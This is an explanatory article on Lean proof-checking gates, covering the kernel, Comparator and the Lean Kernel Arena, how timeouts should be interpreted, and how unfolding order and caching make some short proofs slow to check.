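# Slow proofs, heartbeat limits and timeouts in proof-checking gates

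## How a proof-checking gate works and where its time goes

A proof-checking gate lets a result through only if a program called a checker has accepted a formal proof of it. A formal proof is an argument written in a language exact enough for a program to verify every inference. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that helps them build a proof and then checks it. Lean is a proof assistant developed by an organisation called the Lean FRO. Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

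Proof-checking gates matter more now that AI systems write proofs that nobody wants to read line by line. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave AI models 68 problems from a collection named after Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An answer is accepted only if Lean's *Comparator*, a checking tool from the Lean FRO, accepts a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. Even a correct proof is not accepted until the checker finishes, and checkers do not always finish.

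### From source text to a proof term

A very small theorem is enough to follow the whole path:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
```

The text before `:=` names and states the theorem. The text after `:=` is an instruction. `rfl` is a tactic, a small program that tries to build a proof, and it relies on the principle that everything equals itself.

Lean works through a file one command at a time. Its parser turns the line into a syntax tree, which the elaborator then translates into a much simpler core language where nothing is implicit, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. During this step, the elaborator works out that 2 and 4 are natural numbers, searches for the meaning of `+` that applies to them, and runs the tactic.

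The result is a proof term. In the core language, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, just as 7 is an expression of type "natural number". For the theorem above, the proof term amounts to `Eq.refl 4`, the proof that 4 equals itself.

Lean's users don't have to trust its elaborator, which is large and can be extended with user-written tactics that may have bugs. They rely instead on the kernel, a small program that checks finished terms and definitions. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion. However complicated the search for a proof was, a user can ignore it and run a small checker on the result. Rocq, another proof assistant, separates its kernel from its tactics for the same reason.

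### What the kernel does with the term

The kernel receives the name, the statement and the proof term. It checks that the name is new and that the statement is well formed. Then it computes the type of the term and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement.

In the example the two do not match as text. `Eq.refl 4` has the type `4 = 4`, and the theorem states `2 + 2 = 4`. The kernel accepts the term anyway, because `2 + 2` computes to `4`. Two expressions that the checker accepts as the same after computing and unfolding definitions, with no proof step to connect them, are definitionally equal. The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* allows five kinds of computation step, which go by Greek letters except for the last:

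- Beta: apply a function by putting the argument in place of its variable, so that `(fun x => x + 1) 3` becomes `3 + 1`.
- Delta, or unfolding: replace a defined name by its definition.
- Iota: carry out one step of a definition by cases or by recursion, once it is clear which case applies.
- Zeta: replace a local `let` variable by its value.
- Quotient reduction: evaluate a function on an equivalence class by evaluating it on a representative of the class.

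A few other rules let the kernel treat two expressions as equal without computing their values. The most important is proof irrelevance, under which any two proofs of the same statement count as equal.

For `2 + 2`, the kernel unfolds `+` until it reaches `Nat.add`, the addition of natural numbers. It then uses a shortcut for numerals and adds them with ordinary computer arithmetic. Without the shortcut, it could add them by recursion. In Lean's theory a natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, and adding 2 means taking the successor twice.

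Lean stores a proof as a term, without the complete derivation. The derivation would name every inference rule that the argument uses, and storing it would take a lot of space. A checker can reconstruct it from the term, so leaving it out keeps proofs short but gives the checker more work.

### Through the gate

The check so far is enough for ordinary use, and Lean's editor marks a theorem that passes it with a blue double tick. A gate needs a stronger check because elaboration can run arbitrary code. A submission could switch off the kernel check, insert an unproved theorem into Lean's records, or change what the notation in the statement means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends Comparator as the "gold standard" for checking both.

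Comparator starts from two files. The operator of the gate writes the challenge, which holds the trusted statement with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The submitter supplies the solution, which repeats the statement and proves it. The tool then does the following:

1. It compiles the challenge inside a sandbox, which restricts what the running code can write to.
2. It exports the compiled challenge, again in a sandbox, to a plain data format that lists every definition and theorem in the core language.
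3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that the two statements are identical, along with every definition on which they depend.
5. It checks that the proof assumes no axioms beyond a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones.
6. It replays the solution, which means that a fresh kernel checks every declaration in it again.

So for `two_add_two` the kernel compares `4 = 4` with `2 + 2 = 4` at least twice, once when Lean compiles the solution and once in the replay. The operator can also have the proof checked by nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Adamczewski and Bloom run all of this in a separate container with a clean copy of Lean and no network access. Only the source text of a submission reaches the container, so the gate has to compile it again.

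A gate can lose time at any of these stages. During compilation, a tactic may search for a long time, though Lean limits this with a budget measured in heartbeats, a unit of work. Some tactics also repeat work. For example, `decide` proves a statement by running a procedure that computes whether it is true, and by default Lean runs that computation twice, first in the elaborator and then in the kernel. Very large terms slow down the export and the parsing of the exported file. The replay then repeats every comparison the kernel made during compilation. If one theorem takes the kernel an hour to check during compilation, the operator should expect the replay to take about another hour, and more if a second kernel also has to check it. A quick compilation does not guarantee a quick replay, because if a submission disables the kernel check during compilation, the kernel checks it for the first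 time in the replay.

In *FRO's new verifier*, a public discussion held before Comparator's release, Rute (2025) asked how long the tool takes on a normal proof. Its developer, Henrik Böving, replied that a recent proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one processor core, with a compiled copy of Mathlib already available. Most of that time went on compiling, exporting and parsing. Böving also said that the tool rechecks Mathlib, but 20 seconds cannot cover the whole library, which takes Lean's kernel more than half an hour. The figure presumably covers only the part on which that proof depended.

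Twenty seconds is negligible for a gate that judges final results. In the same discussion, Jannis Limperg was considering a gate for training an AI model by rewarding it for correct proofs, where expensive processors sit idle until each batch of checks is done. Böving guessed that a checker for that purpose would have to return a result within about a second.

### Why checking is usually cheap

Finding a proof involves search, and most of what a search tries fails. By the time a proof term reaches the kernel, the elaborator has filled in every implicit argument and turned recursive definitions into a form the kernel can compute with, so the kernel does not need to search. It goes through the term and makes the comparisons that come up.

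The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite that runs many Lean checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs. In its late November 2026 round, Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, a 5.9 GB export file, which is about 3 MB per second. On the suite's smallest files, a few hundred bytes each, the times in the Arena's *Checker "official"* results cluster around 32 milliseconds. They hardly vary from file to file, so most of that time must be spent starting the program.

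These figures are for typical proofs, and Mathlib is a sample biased towards proofs that check quickly. A proof enters the library only after the kernel has finished checking it, and contributors have reason to rewrite proofs that slow everyone's build. An average over such proofs is a poor guide to the worst one somebody could submit.

The length of a proof also doesn't put a useful limit on the work of checking it. Suppose a function `isPrime` tests a number by trying every smaller number as a divisor, and the theorem is `isPrime 1000003 = true`. The proof term is `Eq.refl true`, and it would be the same for any other prime. To accept it, the kernel has to evaluate `isPrime 1000003` to `true`, which takes about a million trial divisions. Adding a digit to the number makes the statement one character longer and multiplies the divisions by about ten. Mathematicians use proofs of this kind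 deliberately and call the method proof by reflection. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which presents a second Lean kernel, describes such proofs as comparatively rare in Lean, partly because the kernel is not very efficient at them.

The Arena's performance tests show the same thing on real files. One valid proof of 110.6 KB takes the official kernel 14 seconds, though it would take about 0.04 seconds at the speed the kernel reaches on Mathlib. Two other valid tests come from the same family and are both 1.2 MB, but the kernel checks one in 2.7 seconds with about 0.7 GB of memory and the other in 35.5 seconds with 7.8 GB. These files were chosen to strain checkers, so they don't show how often such proofs will reach a gate, but they do show that file size alone isn't enough to set a safe time limit.

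According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel's type checker can run forever on certain inputs. As far as Lean's developers know, this has happened only with code written to cause it, and checks that seemed endless in practice have turned out to be slow, but an operator can't tell the two apart from elapsed time alone.

### Accept, reject and no verdict

A check can therefore end in three ways. If the gate accepts, the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge and uses only permitted axioms, provided that the kernel is correct and the sandbox holds.

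When the kernel rejects a term, the checker has run to the end of its procedure and the term has failed, for example because its type does not match the statement. The theorem may still be true and may have another proof. Carneiro points out that Lean's type checker is incomplete, meaning that it fails to recognise some equalities that hold in the theory, so the kernel can also reject a correct term.

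In the third case, the checker gives no verdict. It hits a time limit, crashes, runs out of memory, or refuses the input because it lacks a feature the proof needs. The Lean Kernel Arena separates this from rejection. A checker there exits with code 1 for an invalid proof and code 2 for a refusal, according to the description of the Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*. The Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as refusals and leaves them out when it scores a checker's correctness. The official kernel runs out of time on one of the Arena's test files, which is only 24 KB long. A kernel called nano-lean accepts the same file, and Carneiro's Lean4Lean rejects it. The Arena treats the file as a corner case in which either answer is tolerable, so the official kernel's timeout cannot be read as an acceptance or a rejection.

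The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "nanoda"* warns that the connection between nanoda and the Arena reports every kind of failure as "rejected". An operator who saw only that word could not tell whether the proof was flawed or the checker had run out of stack space. By contrast, the Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a kernel that runs on a blockchain's virtual machine under a fixed resource budget and reports exhausting that budget as a refusal rather than a rejection.

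A gate, though, can only accept or reject a submission, and it must still do one or the other when its checker stops without a verdict. It has no grounds to accept the submission, but if the proof is valid, keeping it out is a false rejection, and the author may have no way to distinguish that from the rejection of an invalid proof.

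## Three views of what a timeout should mean

Nobody proposes opening the gate when a checker stops without a verdict, but people differ over what the timeout means and who should act on it. On the rejection view, a proof that does not check within the budget has failed, and the prover (the person or program that wrote it) must submit one that checks faster. On the no-verdict view, the operator records that the checker reached no conclusion and may retry the same proof with more time or a different checker. On the predictability view, the mistake came earlier, because the operator should be able to tell from the checker or the proof format, before starting, how much computation a check can take.

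Hardly anyone has defended any of these views as a general policy. Most of the evidence comes from how developers built their systems, such as what a service returns when time runs out or how a benchmark counts a slow proof. A default setting is weaker evidence of a considered position than an argument, since someone may have chosen it with little thought.

### A timeout is a rejection

The operator sets a budget in advance, and the gate opens only if the checker accepts a proof within it. A proof that exceeds the budget is rejected, just as one with a missing step would be, and nobody has to find out why it ran over. This leaves the repair to the author, who can write another proof, since the operator could only wait longer.

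The rule matters most where opening the gate by mistake would be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose secure hardware that permits an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. They draw on proof-carrying code, an older idea in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, so the computer running it only has to check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader scheme with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that certifies that an AI system meets the specification according to the model.

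Both proposals place the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, which implies a way to treat timeouts. If an action needs a checked proof, it remains forbidden until the check finishes, and a controller that has to act now can't wait until tomorrow for the result. This reasoning shows that the gate must stay shut after a timeout, which all sides already accept. It gives less support to recording the timeout as a failure, especially for theorems, where there is no deadline and waiting a day does little harm.

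Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, come closest to arguing that discarding slow proofs is good in itself. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with seven billion parameters, with rewards that depended on Lean's response to the proofs the models wrote. They gave each check 15 seconds, and also tested limits of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit produced the worst models, because even fairly simple proofs ran over and too few attempts earned a reward. The other three limits produced much better models, and those trained with 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat the one trained with 30.

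Kim and Yun attribute this to the discarded proofs. They suggest that a tight limit pushes the model towards short, standard arguments, which carry over better to new problems. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The comparison covers one base model and tracks benchmark scores and response length, not how many of the discarded proofs were valid. The 5-second result also shows a drawback of the rejection view. If the limit is too low, the gate rejects so many good proofs that the model has little to learn from.

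Other developers apply a fixed limit without giving a reason for the rule:

- *Lean-auto* (2025) presents a bridge between Lean and separate automated provers.
- *FATE* (2025) is a set of algebra problems for testing AI models.
- *ProofEvolve* (2026) rechecked a large collection of machine-written proofs and kept the 20,554 that passed.
- *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tests a search tool that helps a model find useful lemmas.
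- *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) studies what models gain from seeing a checker's error messages.

*Lean-auto* explicitly counts a problem that takes more than 10 seconds as a failure. The set-ups in the other papers imply that a timeout also counts as a failure, since a proof counts only once Lean has accepted it.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is the most workable example of treating a timeout as a rejection. It runs a language model in a loop, in which the model edits a Lean file until it submits, and a separate tool, SafeVerify, then checks the submission against the original statement. If SafeVerify times out, h1 treats the proof as rejected and gives the model another round. The model keeps its working file, and a second model summarises what went wrong. Some accepted proofs took more than a thousand rounds, so one extra round for a slow proof adds little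 work.

| System | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Lean-auto* | each problem in a comparison of provers | 10 s |
| Kim and Yun | each proof attempt during training | 15 s |
| *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* | each proof attempt | 120 s and 400,000 heartbeats |
| *FATE* | each answer to a benchmark problem | 300 s |
| *ProofEvolve* | each proof in a collection | 300 s |
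| *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* | each call to the verifier | 600 s |
| Moalla and colleagues | checks in the h1 loop | 600 s and 1,200 s |

The longest limit is 120 times the shortest. A proof that needs four minutes would pass under the limit in *FATE* and fail under the one in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. Whether a proof finishes within a limit set in seconds also depends on the speed of the machine, so "rejected for time" means little unless the operator publishes the limit and the hardware.

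*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) offers encouraging evidence that provers can stay within a budget. AI agents wrote 59,340 lines of Lean in 57 files and never raised the default budget of 200,000 heartbeats per declaration. Recompiling one of the heavier files took between 6 and 14 seconds. But this shows only that one body of mathematics fits the default. A theorem whose only known proof rests on a long computation may have no quick proof, and requiring one would then keep the theorem out.

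### A timeout is no verdict

A checker that runs out of time has found no error in the proof. On the no-verdict view, a record that reads "rejected" is therefore false and will mislead anyone who relies on it later.

Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) state in *SeQLean* that a timeout is no verdict in either direction, and that a larger budget can change the outcome. Their system checks database queries that an AI model has translated from ordinary language. It asks for two translations of the same question and tries to prove in Lean that both give the same answer on every possible database. If the attempt fails, either the queries differ or Lean's automation was too weak to show that they agree. The system reports a difference only when it finds a database on which the two queries give different answers.

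They also warn against sorting results by exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, because this puts attempts that run out of heartbeats in the wrong category. Within a single attempt, SeQLean tries several proof methods in order of how much computation they need and gives each its own heartbeat allowance, so a slow method cannot use up the time for later ones.

SeQLean's timeout mainly limits the search for a proof, whereas most gates receive a finished proof and only have to check it. A failed search is even weaker evidence than a slow check, because there may be no proof to find. But neither refutes anything, which is the basis of the no-verdict view.

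The Lean Kernel Arena counts timeouts and crashes as refusals, which have little effect on a checker's ranking. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject. The third criterion is speed on Mathlib, where a checker that cannot finish ranks below those that can, and the last is the number of refusals.

In the late November 2026 round, a kernel called overfull, written in the typesetting language TeX, gave no verdict on 67 of the 247 tests that have a known answer, and it timed out on Mathlib. Lean4Lean checked Mathlib in about 40 minutes but rejected seven valid proofs. The Arena ranks overfull above Lean4Lean because it treats one wrong answer as worse than any number of timeouts.

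That ordering suits a test suite, which comes with the right answers and is used to judge checkers, because nobody needs overfull to accept a theorem. At a gate, whoever submitted a refused proof is still waiting, and it matters whether the operator does anything more with the proof after refusing it.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes Axiom Math's cloud service for checking and editing Lean proofs, which has handled more than 500 million requests. According to Axiom Math's *Tool Troubleshooting*, each request gets 120 seconds and 16 GB of memory by default, and the caller can raise the time limit to at most 900 seconds. The service returns a `LeanTimeout` error if time runs out and a `LeanResourceExceeded` error if memory runs out. If the proof is invalid, the service instead returns a completed response whose `okay` field is false.

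The advice that goes with `LeanTimeout` is to simplify the input or raise the timeout. Simplifying the input fits the rejection view, and raising the timeout fits the no-verdict view. AXLE combines the two in practice. The caller can set the timeout as high as 900 seconds, and beyond that only a simpler proof will help, though the service still calls the result a timeout.

AXLE does not always distinguish a timeout from an invalid proof. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* explains that callers can raise Lean's heartbeat budget as well as the time limit, and `okay` is true only if the Lean compiler reported no errors. Lean reports an exhausted heartbeat budget as an error, so a proof that runs out of heartbeats comes back with `okay` set to false, just like a proof with a mistake in it. The caller has to read the error message to tell the two apart. The same slow proof can therefore return "timeout"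 or "invalid" depending on which limit it reaches first.

An early AXLE endpoint for running Lean's Comparator had a similar weakness. It set `okay` to true if the output contained "Your solution is okay!" A run that stops early cannot print that sentence, so a program that read only `okay` could not tell an interrupted check from a failed one. Designers can end up with the rejection view without choosing it.

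Xin and colleagues reported timeouts separately from failures when they measured their own service. Of 5,000 proofs with a limit of 150 seconds each, 4,708 passed, 287 failed and 5 timed out. They also compared AXLE's checker with Comparator on 1,000 requests from real use. Comparator had not finished 62 of them after 600 seconds, so they called those cases inconclusive and calculated the rate of agreement from the other 938, on which the two tools always agreed. AXLE's checker reached a verdict on all 1,000, but it does less work because it relies on the compilation and does not replay the proof. A second checker can return a verdict where the first one timed out, but that verdict may carry a weaker guarantee.

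The best practical argument for the no-verdict view may be that a timeout can have nothing to do with the proof. In April 2026 Axiom Math fixed a bug that had cut off requests before they reached their time limit. A gate that recorded every interruption as a rejection would have counted this fault in the service against the proofs. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* retries after temporary infrastructure failures, which guards against part of this problem. *Magenta* (2026), which describes another AI prover, lists resource limits and timeouts as a separate kind of error, accounting for roughly 3% to 9% of failures depending on the prover and the stage. A developer can record timeouts separately in this way and still send every slow proof back to be rewritten.

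The drawback of the no-verdict view is that it provides no natural stopping point. If 10 minutes without an answer is not a rejection, neither is 10 hours. The operator has to decide how many times to extend the budget and who pays for the extra computing, and the theorem remains unaccepted in the meantime.

### The cost of checking should be predictable

Both views so far assume that nobody knows how long a check will last until it ends. This is no longer true if the checker meters its own work and stops at an exact limit, or if the proof spells out every step of computation, so that its length determines how long it takes to check.

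Ethereum, a blockchain on which many computers run the same programs and must agree on the results, already meters computation in units called gas. Its virtual machine assigns each basic operation an amount of gas. Whoever starts a program sets a gas limit, and if the gas runs out, the program stops and its effects are undone. The count does not depend on hardware speed, so every computer stops the program at the same operation.

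The kernel evmlean checks Lean proofs on this machine. Anyone can repeat a check on another blockchain of the same kind and get the same result with the same amount of computation. A busy or outdated server therefore cannot change the outcome, which removes one of the main objections to rejecting proofs for slowness. If a proof does not check within a given budget on a given version of the kernel, others can confirm it.

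The tradeoff is a large loss of speed and coverage. In the Lean Kernel Arena, evmlean has given no wrong verdict, but it reaches a verdict on only 106 of the 150 valid proofs. It declines all nine of the large library exports, including the most basic part of Lean's own library, a 3.6 MB file that the official kernel checks in 0.38 seconds. It completes five of the 46 performance tests and is 51 to 603 times slower than the official kernel on those five. The program is also too big for Ethereum's current program size limit, so it can run only on test networks or related chains that allow larger programs.

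Metering did not eliminate timeouts either. On six tests, evmlean was still running when the Arena's own time limit expired. Two of the six are corner cases. The other four are valid proofs, three of which the official kernel checks in less than a tenth of a second. A gas limit caps the amount of work, but if the cap is high and the machine is slow, the operator's time limit will still expire first. The operator also knows only the maximum work a check can do, and has to run it to find out how much work a particular proof needs.

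Explicit proof formats go further. Suppose that Lean's kernel could not compute `2 + 2` itself, and that the proof of `2 + 2 = 4` had to cite the two rules that define addition: `a + 0 = a`, and `a + S b = S (a + b)`, where `S` means "the next number after". The proof would then go like this:

1. `2 + 2 = S (2 + 1)`, by the second rule, because 2 is `S 1`.
2. `2 + 1 = S (2 + 0)`, by the second rule, because 1 is `S 0`.
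3. `2 + 0 = 2`, by the first rule.
4. `2 + 1 = S 2`, which is 3, by putting line 3 into line 2.
5. `2 + 2 = S 3`, which is 4, by putting line 4 into line 1.

A program checks each line by matching it against the rule that the line cites. It never has to choose which definition to unfold or how far to unfold it, so the total time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. An operator can estimate from the file's size how long the check will take, which is impossible with Lean's proof terms.

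Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, has also designed a system on this principle. *Metamath Zero* (2020) describes a proof language in which the author has to mark every unfolding of a definition, and a binary format that a program can verify in essentially linear time. Its checker verifies the main library of Metamath, an older proof language for set theory, in under 200 milliseconds. Carneiro wanted to build a small, fast checker that people could trust, rather than set a policy for gates, but a gate that used it would also get predictable checking.

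SAT solvers, which are programs that solve large logic puzzles, went through a similar change. When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can output a proof, which is a long list of derived facts. In an older format called DRAT, the checker has to work out why each fact follows. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2017) introduced a format called LRAT, in which each line also names the earlier lines that justify it, so the checker only has to follow the references. A program still has to find those references, but it does so once, before the proof reaches the checker, and it does not have to be trusted.

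The main drawback of an explicit format is file size. An explicit proof of `isPrime 1000003 = true` would have to list the million or so trial divisions that Lean's proof term leaves to the kernel. Even at 20 bytes per division, the file would be about 20 MB. The author would do better to look for a different argument. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short certificate, and checking one for a number of this size would take a few hundred multiplications. An explicit format therefore gives provers a reason to find efficient proofs, which is also the aim of the rejection view, but it cannot help when no efficient proof exists.

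Removing built-in computation would also make some things harder to express. Lean automatically treats a list whose type fixes its length at `2 + 2` as a list of length 4. Without built-in computation, every use of that fact would need an explicit conversion, and the conversions would accumulate in later statements and proofs. Tactics that rely on the kernel to compute, such as `decide`, would have to produce a full record of the computation instead. Users would give up much of what makes Lean pleasant to use for the sake of the small share of proofs that check slowly.

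Even with a predictable format, the operator still has to decide how large a file to accept, and a valid proof may exceed that size. But the gate refuses an oversized file immediately, and anyone can verify the reason by looking at the file.

### Where the views part

The choice between the three views depends more on facts about checkers, such as how long checking can take in the worst case, than on principle. If the slowest realistic proof took an hour, an operator who judges final results could wait, and there would be little reason to put up with explicit proofs or metered kernels. If a short file can take a kernel years to check, extending the budget will not always help, and the case for predictable checking times becomes much stronger.

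All three views also depend on the limit stopping the checker once it is reached. A limit that covers Lean's elaborator but not its kernel would let a slow kernel check keep running.

The rejection view also assumes that the proof causes the slowness, which justifies asking the prover to fix it. If a different kernel checks the same file in a fraction of the time, rejection makes the prover compensate for the operator's choice of software, and adding a second checker is more sensible.

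The main worry about the no-verdict view is load. Each extension uses computing time, and an AI system can produce submissions much faster than a person can. How generous an operator can be with extensions depends on whether generated proofs could overload the gate, by accident or on purpose.

The last disagreement is about whether a timeout suggests that a submission is invalid. A timeout doesn't prove this, but it might be evidence for it. Treating timeouts as rejections would save a great deal of effort and exclude almost no valid proofs if nearly all the proofs that time out were invalid. If many of them are valid, the rule rejects true, proven results without the operator ever learning how many.

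## How comparing definitions can make a short proof slow

When a short proof takes a long time to check, the kernel is usually spending that time determining whether two expressions are definitionally equal. A proof term doesn't record which definitions to unfold or in what order, so the kernel decides this by fixed rules. Different unfolding choices lead to the same answer, but the time they take can range from a microsecond to a year.

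### How the kernel compares two expressions

The simplest method is to compute both sides until no further step applies and then compare the results. Courant and Leroy (2025), in *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker*, point out that this can waste any amount of work. If `F 20` takes an hour to compute, a checker using this method needs two hours to find that `F 20` equals `F 20`. Proof assistants therefore compute a little at a time and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

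Lean's kernel roughly follows the steps below. The *Definitional equality* chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes most of them, and Carneiro built Lean4Lean to follow the same steps in the same order.

1. Try the quick tests. If both sides are the same object in memory, they are equal. If both are functions, compare their argument types and then their bodies.
2. Reduce each side to head form. The head of an expression is its outermost operation. The kernel applies functions to their arguments and resolves definitions by cases until the head can go no further, but it leaves the inner parts alone and unfolds no named definitions yet. Then it repeats the quick tests.
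3. If both sides are proofs, compare only the statements they prove.
4. If the heads are two different definitions, choose which to unfold. Every definition has a height, which is one more than the greatest height among the definitions it uses. The kernel unfolds the higher one, so a definition of height 12 goes before one of height 10. If the heights are equal, it unfolds both.
5. If both heads are the same definition, compare the arguments in pairs. If they all match, the two sides are equal and the definition can stay folded.
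6. If some pair of arguments doesn't match, record the failure, unfold the definition on both sides and go back to step 2.
7. When nothing is left to unfold, compare what remains piece by piece, with a few special rules. One of them treats two records as equal if all their fields are equal. If this fails too, the answer is no.

Suppose `double x` is defined as `x + x`, and a proof depends on the two being equal for an unknown number `x`. The heads are `double` and `+`. The definition of `double` uses `+`, so `double` has the greater height and the kernel unfolds it. Both sides are now `x + x`, and a quick test ends the comparison.

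The height rule works well when one side is written in terms of the other. Unfolding `double` can lead to `+`, but unfolding `+` can never lead to `double`. When the two definitions are unrelated, height is a much weaker guide, because the number of layers of definitions beneath a side is a poor predictor of how long that side takes to compute.

Step 5 lets the kernel skip the whole computation if the arguments match. If they don't, the time spent comparing them is wasted and the kernel must still unfold the definition, because a function can return the same result for different arguments. For example, multiplying 5 by zero gives the same number as multiplying 7 by zero.

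### Sharing and caching

Some comparisons repeat the same smaller comparison many times. Let t(0) be 4, and let t(n+1) be a pair whose two halves are both t(n). Then t(1) is (4, 4), and t(2) is ((4, 4), (4, 4)). Let s(n) be built the same way, but starting from `2 + 2` instead of 4. To check that t(n) equals s(n), the kernel compares the left halves of the two pairs and then the right halves.

If the kernel keeps no record of earlier answers, the number of comparisons C(n) satisfies C(0) = 1 and C(n+1) = 1 + 2 × C(n), so C(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 3, that is 15 comparisons.

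A kernel with a cache keeps a table of the comparisons it has already made and their results. Once it finds that the left halves are equal, it looks up the result for the right halves, because that comparison is the same. Each level then adds one new comparison, for a total of n + 1.

| Levels (n) | Comparisons without a cache | Comparisons with a cache |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 11 |
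| 20 | 2,097,151 | 21 |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 41 |

At a million comparisons per second, 40 levels would take about 25 days without a cache, and 60 levels would take about 73,000 years.

The cache depends on sharing, which means that Lean can store a repeated subexpression once and have every use point to that copy. With sharing, t(40) takes up only 41 objects in memory. Written out in full, it would contain about a trillion copies of the number 4, and a checker would run out of memory before it compared anything. Sharing also lets the kernel recognise a repeated comparison quickly, because both expressions are the same objects as before. Lean's export format shares subexpressions too, which is one reason a small file can contain an enormous expression.

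The Lean Kernel Arena has a very similar test, *Test "perf/repeated-subproblem"*. Its two trees of depth 20 contain about a million pairs of nodes to compare, but only 20 are distinct. The official kernel takes 32.8 milliseconds, about as long as it needs to start up and check a trivial file, so it must be reusing its results. Rocq does less of this. Courant and Leroy timed version 8.15.2 on a similar pair of trees with 15 levels, and it took 18 milliseconds because it compared the same subtrees many times. Their own checker, which shares the repeated work, took 0.09 milliseconds.

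Lean's kernel also caches failures. When a comparison of arguments fails at step 5, the kernel records the pair so that it doesn't repeat the comparison. *Definitional equality* calls this caching critical for performance.

A checker also needs to cache the types of expressions. The Arena's *Test "perf/app-lam"* applies a constant to two identical functions at each of many nested levels. A checker that worked out the type of each function separately would double its work at every level. The official kernel avoids this doubling, but it still takes 4.87 seconds and 1.4 GB of memory to check the 1.2 MB file.

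A cache only helps with exact repeats, and the one in Lean's kernel can miss some comparisons that are the same in substance. Carneiro explains that the kernel replaces a function's variable with a freshly named one each time it enters the function's body. Two visits to the same body can therefore produce expressions that differ only in a name, and the cache treats them as different.

### Unfolding the wrong side

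Courant and Leroy give an example with two functions, `even` and `odd`, that call each other. At zero, `even` returns `true` and `odd` returns `false`. For any larger number, each function subtracts one and passes the result to the other, so `even 3` becomes `odd 2`, then `even 1`, then `odd 0`, which is `false`.

A checker is checking whether `odd 999999` equals `even 1000000`. If it unfolds the right side first, `even 1000000` becomes `odd 999999`. The two sides are then identical, so the comparison ends after one step.

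If the checker unfolds the left side first, `odd 999999` becomes `even 999998`, which it must compare with `even 1000000`. The heads match but the arguments don't, so it unfolds both and gets `odd 999997` and `odd 999999`. The two numbers stay two apart, so the checker goes through about a million rounds before the left side reaches zero and it finds that both sides are `true`. Nothing in the original expressions shows that the right side is the better one to unfold, and the height rule doesn't help because each function uses the other.

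Whether to compare arguments before unfolding is just as hard to settle in advance. Suppose `exp2 n` computes 2ⁿ slowly, and `zero n` ignores its argument and returns 0. Courant and Leroy timed Rocq on two questions:

- Is `exp2 15` equal to `exp2 (14 + 1)`? Rocq compares the arguments, finds that `14 + 1` is 15, and finishes in about 30 microseconds.
- Is `zero (exp2 15)` equal to `zero (exp2 16)`? Rocq again starts with the arguments. It computes two large numbers, finds that they differ, and only then unfolds `zero`. This takes 0.14 seconds, several thousand times as long, although unfolding `zero` first would have given 0 on both sides at once.

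Even the order of the halves in a pair can affect how long a comparison takes. Rocq compares arguments from right to left, so it takes about 4 microseconds to find that `(exp2 15, false)` and `(exp2 16, true)` differ, but 0.61 seconds if the halves of each pair are swapped.

Courant and Leroy's remedy is a checker that works on all the possible routes in turn, a little at a time, and stops when any of them produces an answer. If the answer has a short derivation, the checker's running time is at most exponential in the length of that derivation. A checker that follows one route to its end before trying another has no such guarantee, because it can spend any amount of time on a bad route.

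Their method is slower where the usual rules work well. Comparing `exp2 15` with `exp2 (14 + 1)` took 6 milliseconds in their full version and 30 microseconds in Rocq. Comparing an expression containing 30 nested function calls with an identical copy of itself took 0.15 seconds in their full version and about 20 microseconds in Rocq. These are prototype timings on very small inputs, since larger ones overflowed the stack, so they are a better guide to which comparisons are slow than to how long real proofs would take.

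### What the Arena's tests isolate

Several of the Arena's performance tests come from Courant and Leroy's examples, rewritten for Lean. Each is built so that the running time depends mostly on one choice in the checker.

*Test "perf/discarded-argument"* repeats the problem with `zero`. It compares two calls to `dropArg`, a function that ignores its argument, where the arguments are slow computations of 200 and 201. Unfolding `dropArg` first would show that the calls are equal in a fixed number of steps. The official kernel takes 169 milliseconds, about 137 more than it needs for a trivial file, which is consistent with comparing the arguments first. The work on the arguments grows with the square of the number, so replacing 200 with 2,000 should raise the time to around 14 seconds while barely changing the file.

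The opposite choice is faster in *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"*, where the arguments are two ways of writing 1,000 and comparing them first avoids a slow computation on both sides. The official kernel finishes in 40.3 milliseconds. Changing the rule to speed up the first test could therefore slow down this one, and mathematicians write proofs of both kinds.

In *Test "perf/shared-subterm"*, two functions measure the leftmost branch of a tree with 1,000 levels. Written out in full, the tree would have about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes. The official kernel finishes in 61.9 milliseconds because it works on the shared form instead of the full tree.

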